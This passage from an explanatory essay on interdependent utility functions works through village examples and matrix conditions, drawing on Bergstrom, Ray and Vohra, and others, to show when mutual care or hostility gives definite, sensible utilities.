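If Ana had no personal goal either, her utility would have to equal a quarter of itself, so both utilities would be 0 whatever the village built. A share of less than 1 therefore settles the question we couldn't answer when each woman cared only about the other's goal, but it does so by making both goals worth nothing.

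Larger shares cause more trouble.

| Share each gives the other | Personal parts 10 and 0 | Personal parts 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3 and 6.7 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | No solution | Any number, the same for both |
| 2 | −3.3 and −6.7 | 0 and 0 |

With shares of 1 and personal parts of 10 and 0, Ana's utility would have to be 10 more than itself. Each round of calculation adds another 10 to both women's utilities, without end. Without personal parts, any two equal utilities for Ana and Chloe satisfy the equations.

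The last row has a unique solution, but it is absurd. Ana wants the clinic and both women care about each other, yet in the solution both are worse off with the clinic than with nothing. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) quotes the economist David Pearce's complaint that results like this don't match any plausible story about how people's feelings would adjust. If Ana gains 10, Chloe should gain 20, then Ana another 40, and so on. These gains keep growing, so they never approach the equations' solution of −3.3 for Ana and −6.7 for Chloe.

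Shares don't have to be constant. In an example that Ray and Vohra take from Vásquez and Weretka, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1, so they are either happy together or unhappy together. Ray and Vohra don't dismiss such cases as mistakes. There may well be couples like this, but the clerk couldn't put a single number on how well they were doing.

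### When the equations have one sensible solution

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses a property of matrices called a dominant diagonal to study when people who care about each other's utilities end up with definite utilities of their own. In its simplest form, this property requires that the shares each person gives to everyone else add up to less than 1, ignoring minus signs. Each person's own goals then outweigh the combined effect of everyone else's utility.

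The condition has to hold for the whole group, not just each pair. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a personal part of 10 and give each of the others a share of 0.6. If the group were only two of them, each would have a utility of 10/0.4 = 25. With all three, the shares each person gives add up to 1.2, and the equations give everyone a utility of 10/(1 − 1.2) = −50.

Since shares depend on the units we use, it is enough for the condition to hold in some choice of units. For example, Ana could give Chloe a share of 2 if Chloe gave her only 0.25. If their personal parts were 10 and 0, Ana's utility would be 20 and Chloe's 5. For two people with constant shares, the condition is that the product of the shares is less than 1 in absolute value.

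With many people, matrices keep the calculation short. Write **p** for the list of personal parts, **u** for the list of utilities and **S** for the table of shares, where each row shows how much one person cares about each of the others. Then

**u** = **p** + **Su**

Moving **Su** to the left gives (**I** − **S**)**u** = **p**, where **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solution is

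**u** = (**I** − **S**)⁻¹**p**

If the shares meet Bergstrom's condition, this equals **p** + **Sp** + **S**²**p** + …, which is the step-by-step calculation. The first term is what people get from their own goals, the second is what they gain when the people they care about reach theirs, and so on.

There is exactly one solution whenever the determinant of **I** − **S** isn't zero. For two people who give each other shares *a* and *b*, the determinant is 1 − *ab*. This is zero when both shares are 1, which explains the trouble with that case. But when both shares are 2, the determinant is −3, so we need a stronger condition to exclude that case.

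Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, require the determinant to be positive for the whole group and for every smaller group within it. For two people, this means *ab* must be less than 1. They interpret the condition as ruling out self-confirming feelings. Suppose Ana and Chloe each overestimate the other's utility by 5. With shares of 0.5, each is only 2.5 better off as a result, so both estimates are still too high. With shares of 1, each really is 5 better off, so both estimates become correct.

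This condition allows much stronger feelings when one person is hostile. Suppose Malefa has a personal goal worth 10 and gives Bonnie a share of −1, while Bonnie has no personal goal and gives Malefa a share of 1. The product of their shares is −1, which is less than 1, so there is a unique solution, in which both have a utility of 5. But the step-by-step calculation never reaches it. Malefa starts at 10, which raises Bonnie to 10, which lowers Malefa to 0, which lowers Bonnie to 0, and the cycle repeats. The calculation settles only if the product is between −1 and 1.

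Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it has exactly one solution and utilities can't grow without limit. The second requirement means that putting extreme enough utilities into the equations produces less extreme ones. For two people with constant shares, coherence requires both shares to lie between −1 and 1. If shares vary, a system can be incoherent even when each share stays below 1. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, each person's share approaches 1 as the other becomes happier, and for one pair of actions, no finite utilities solve the equations.

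An example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom shows what can happen without coherence. Two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy, each enjoy whiskey, but each also subtracts twice the other's utility from his own. Solving the equations gives

Hatfield's utility = −1/3 × his own whiskey + 2/3 × McCoy's whiskey

and the reverse for McCoy. Each man likes whiskey, but the equations make him worse off for drinking it, so neither drinks and both have a utility of 0. If each drank one unit, both would have 1/3.

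Ray and Vohra prove that this can't happen in a coherent system. If everyone does what is best for themselves given what the others do, no other set of actions would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The result holds for any mixture of love and hate, provided that each person's actions affect others only through that person's own utility, and that the system stays coherent when we hold some people's utilities fixed. The village's budget doesn't meet the first condition, because money spent on Ana's clinic isn't available for Ben's park.

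### A village of helpers

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, use a version in which the weights each person gives to their own goals and to the other person's utility add up to 1. If Ana gives her own goals a weight of *w*,

Ana's utility = *w* × personal part + (1 − *w*) × Chloe's utility

When *w* is 0 for both women, the equations require only that Ana's utility equal Chloe's. Simon and colleagues exclude this case because it doesn't show how much utility either woman has.

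But the problem disappears if even one of them has a goal of her own, however little weight she gives it. Suppose Chloe cares only about Ana's utility, while Ana gives a weight of 0.01 to care for her child and 0.99 to Chloe's utility. Chloe's utility equals Ana's, so for the clinic, Ana's utility = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × Ana's utility, which makes it 10. Both women now give the clinic 10, the road 6 and the park 0.

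The same would be true in a village of a hundred people if everyone but Ana wanted only to raise the average utility of everybody else. Suppose Ana gave a weight of 0.01 to her child's care and the rest to the average utility of the others. All hundred villagers would then give the clinic 10, the road 6 and the park 0. Ana's small goal would determine what the whole village should do, because nobody else would have a goal about anything other than people's utility.

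Concern for others can lead people with goals of their own to agree, but it doesn't always. Suppose Ana's goal is a clinic, worth 10 to her, and Ben's is a park, worth 12 to him. If each gives equal weight to their own goal and the other's utility, Ana values the clinic at 6.7 and the park at 4, while Ben values them at 3.3 and 8, so they still disagree. If each gave their own goal a weight below one sixth, Ana would prefer the park too, because it is worth more to Ben than the clinic is to her. Their utilities would be close but not equal. Simon and colleagues show that two people who each give some weight to their own goals have identical utilities for every outcome only if the personal parts of their utilities are also identical.

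Pure helpers can't give the village a reason to build something that nobody wants for any other reason. If neither Ana nor Ben wants a swimming pool, a hundred people who want only to help them won't want one either. But helpers can affect how the village should choose between projects that Ana and Ben do want. Heifetz and colleagues show that adding up people's full utilities amounts to adding up the personal parts, with weights that depend on who cares about whom.

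For example, suppose the shares between Ana and Chloe are 0.5, and Ben cares only about his walk. The totals are then 20 for the clinic, 15 for the road and 12 for the park. Each point of Ana's personal goal counts twice because the totals include everything that she and Chloe gain from each other's gains. If we add only the personal parts, the park wins, as before.

Simon and colleagues discuss an objection by Bell and Keeney that letting people care about each other's full utility leads to double counting and an endless calculation. They reply that we can avoid the endless calculation by solving the equations directly. This works well for finding out what Ana prefers, but it doesn't determine how much weight the village should give her.

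So the village does better to add only the personal parts, as the argument about Chloe's concern suggested. The worry was that people who only want to help would then have no goals to count, but if everyone in the village were like that, counting their goals wouldn't give them any influence either. Every project would score 0 if the shares added up to less than 1, and the equations would allow any number if they added up to exactly 1.

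Real helpers usually have other goals too. Two friends may each say they want to eat wherever the other wants, although one of them slightly prefers noodles. If she hides this out of politeness, her friend can't give her what she wants. The clerk should therefore ask helpers what they would choose if nobody else minded. Many helpers also want their neighbours to be healthy or free from pain, and these are goals about the world that the village can act on. If nobody in the village has any such goal, the council can toss a coin, because whatever it builds will serve people's goals equally well.
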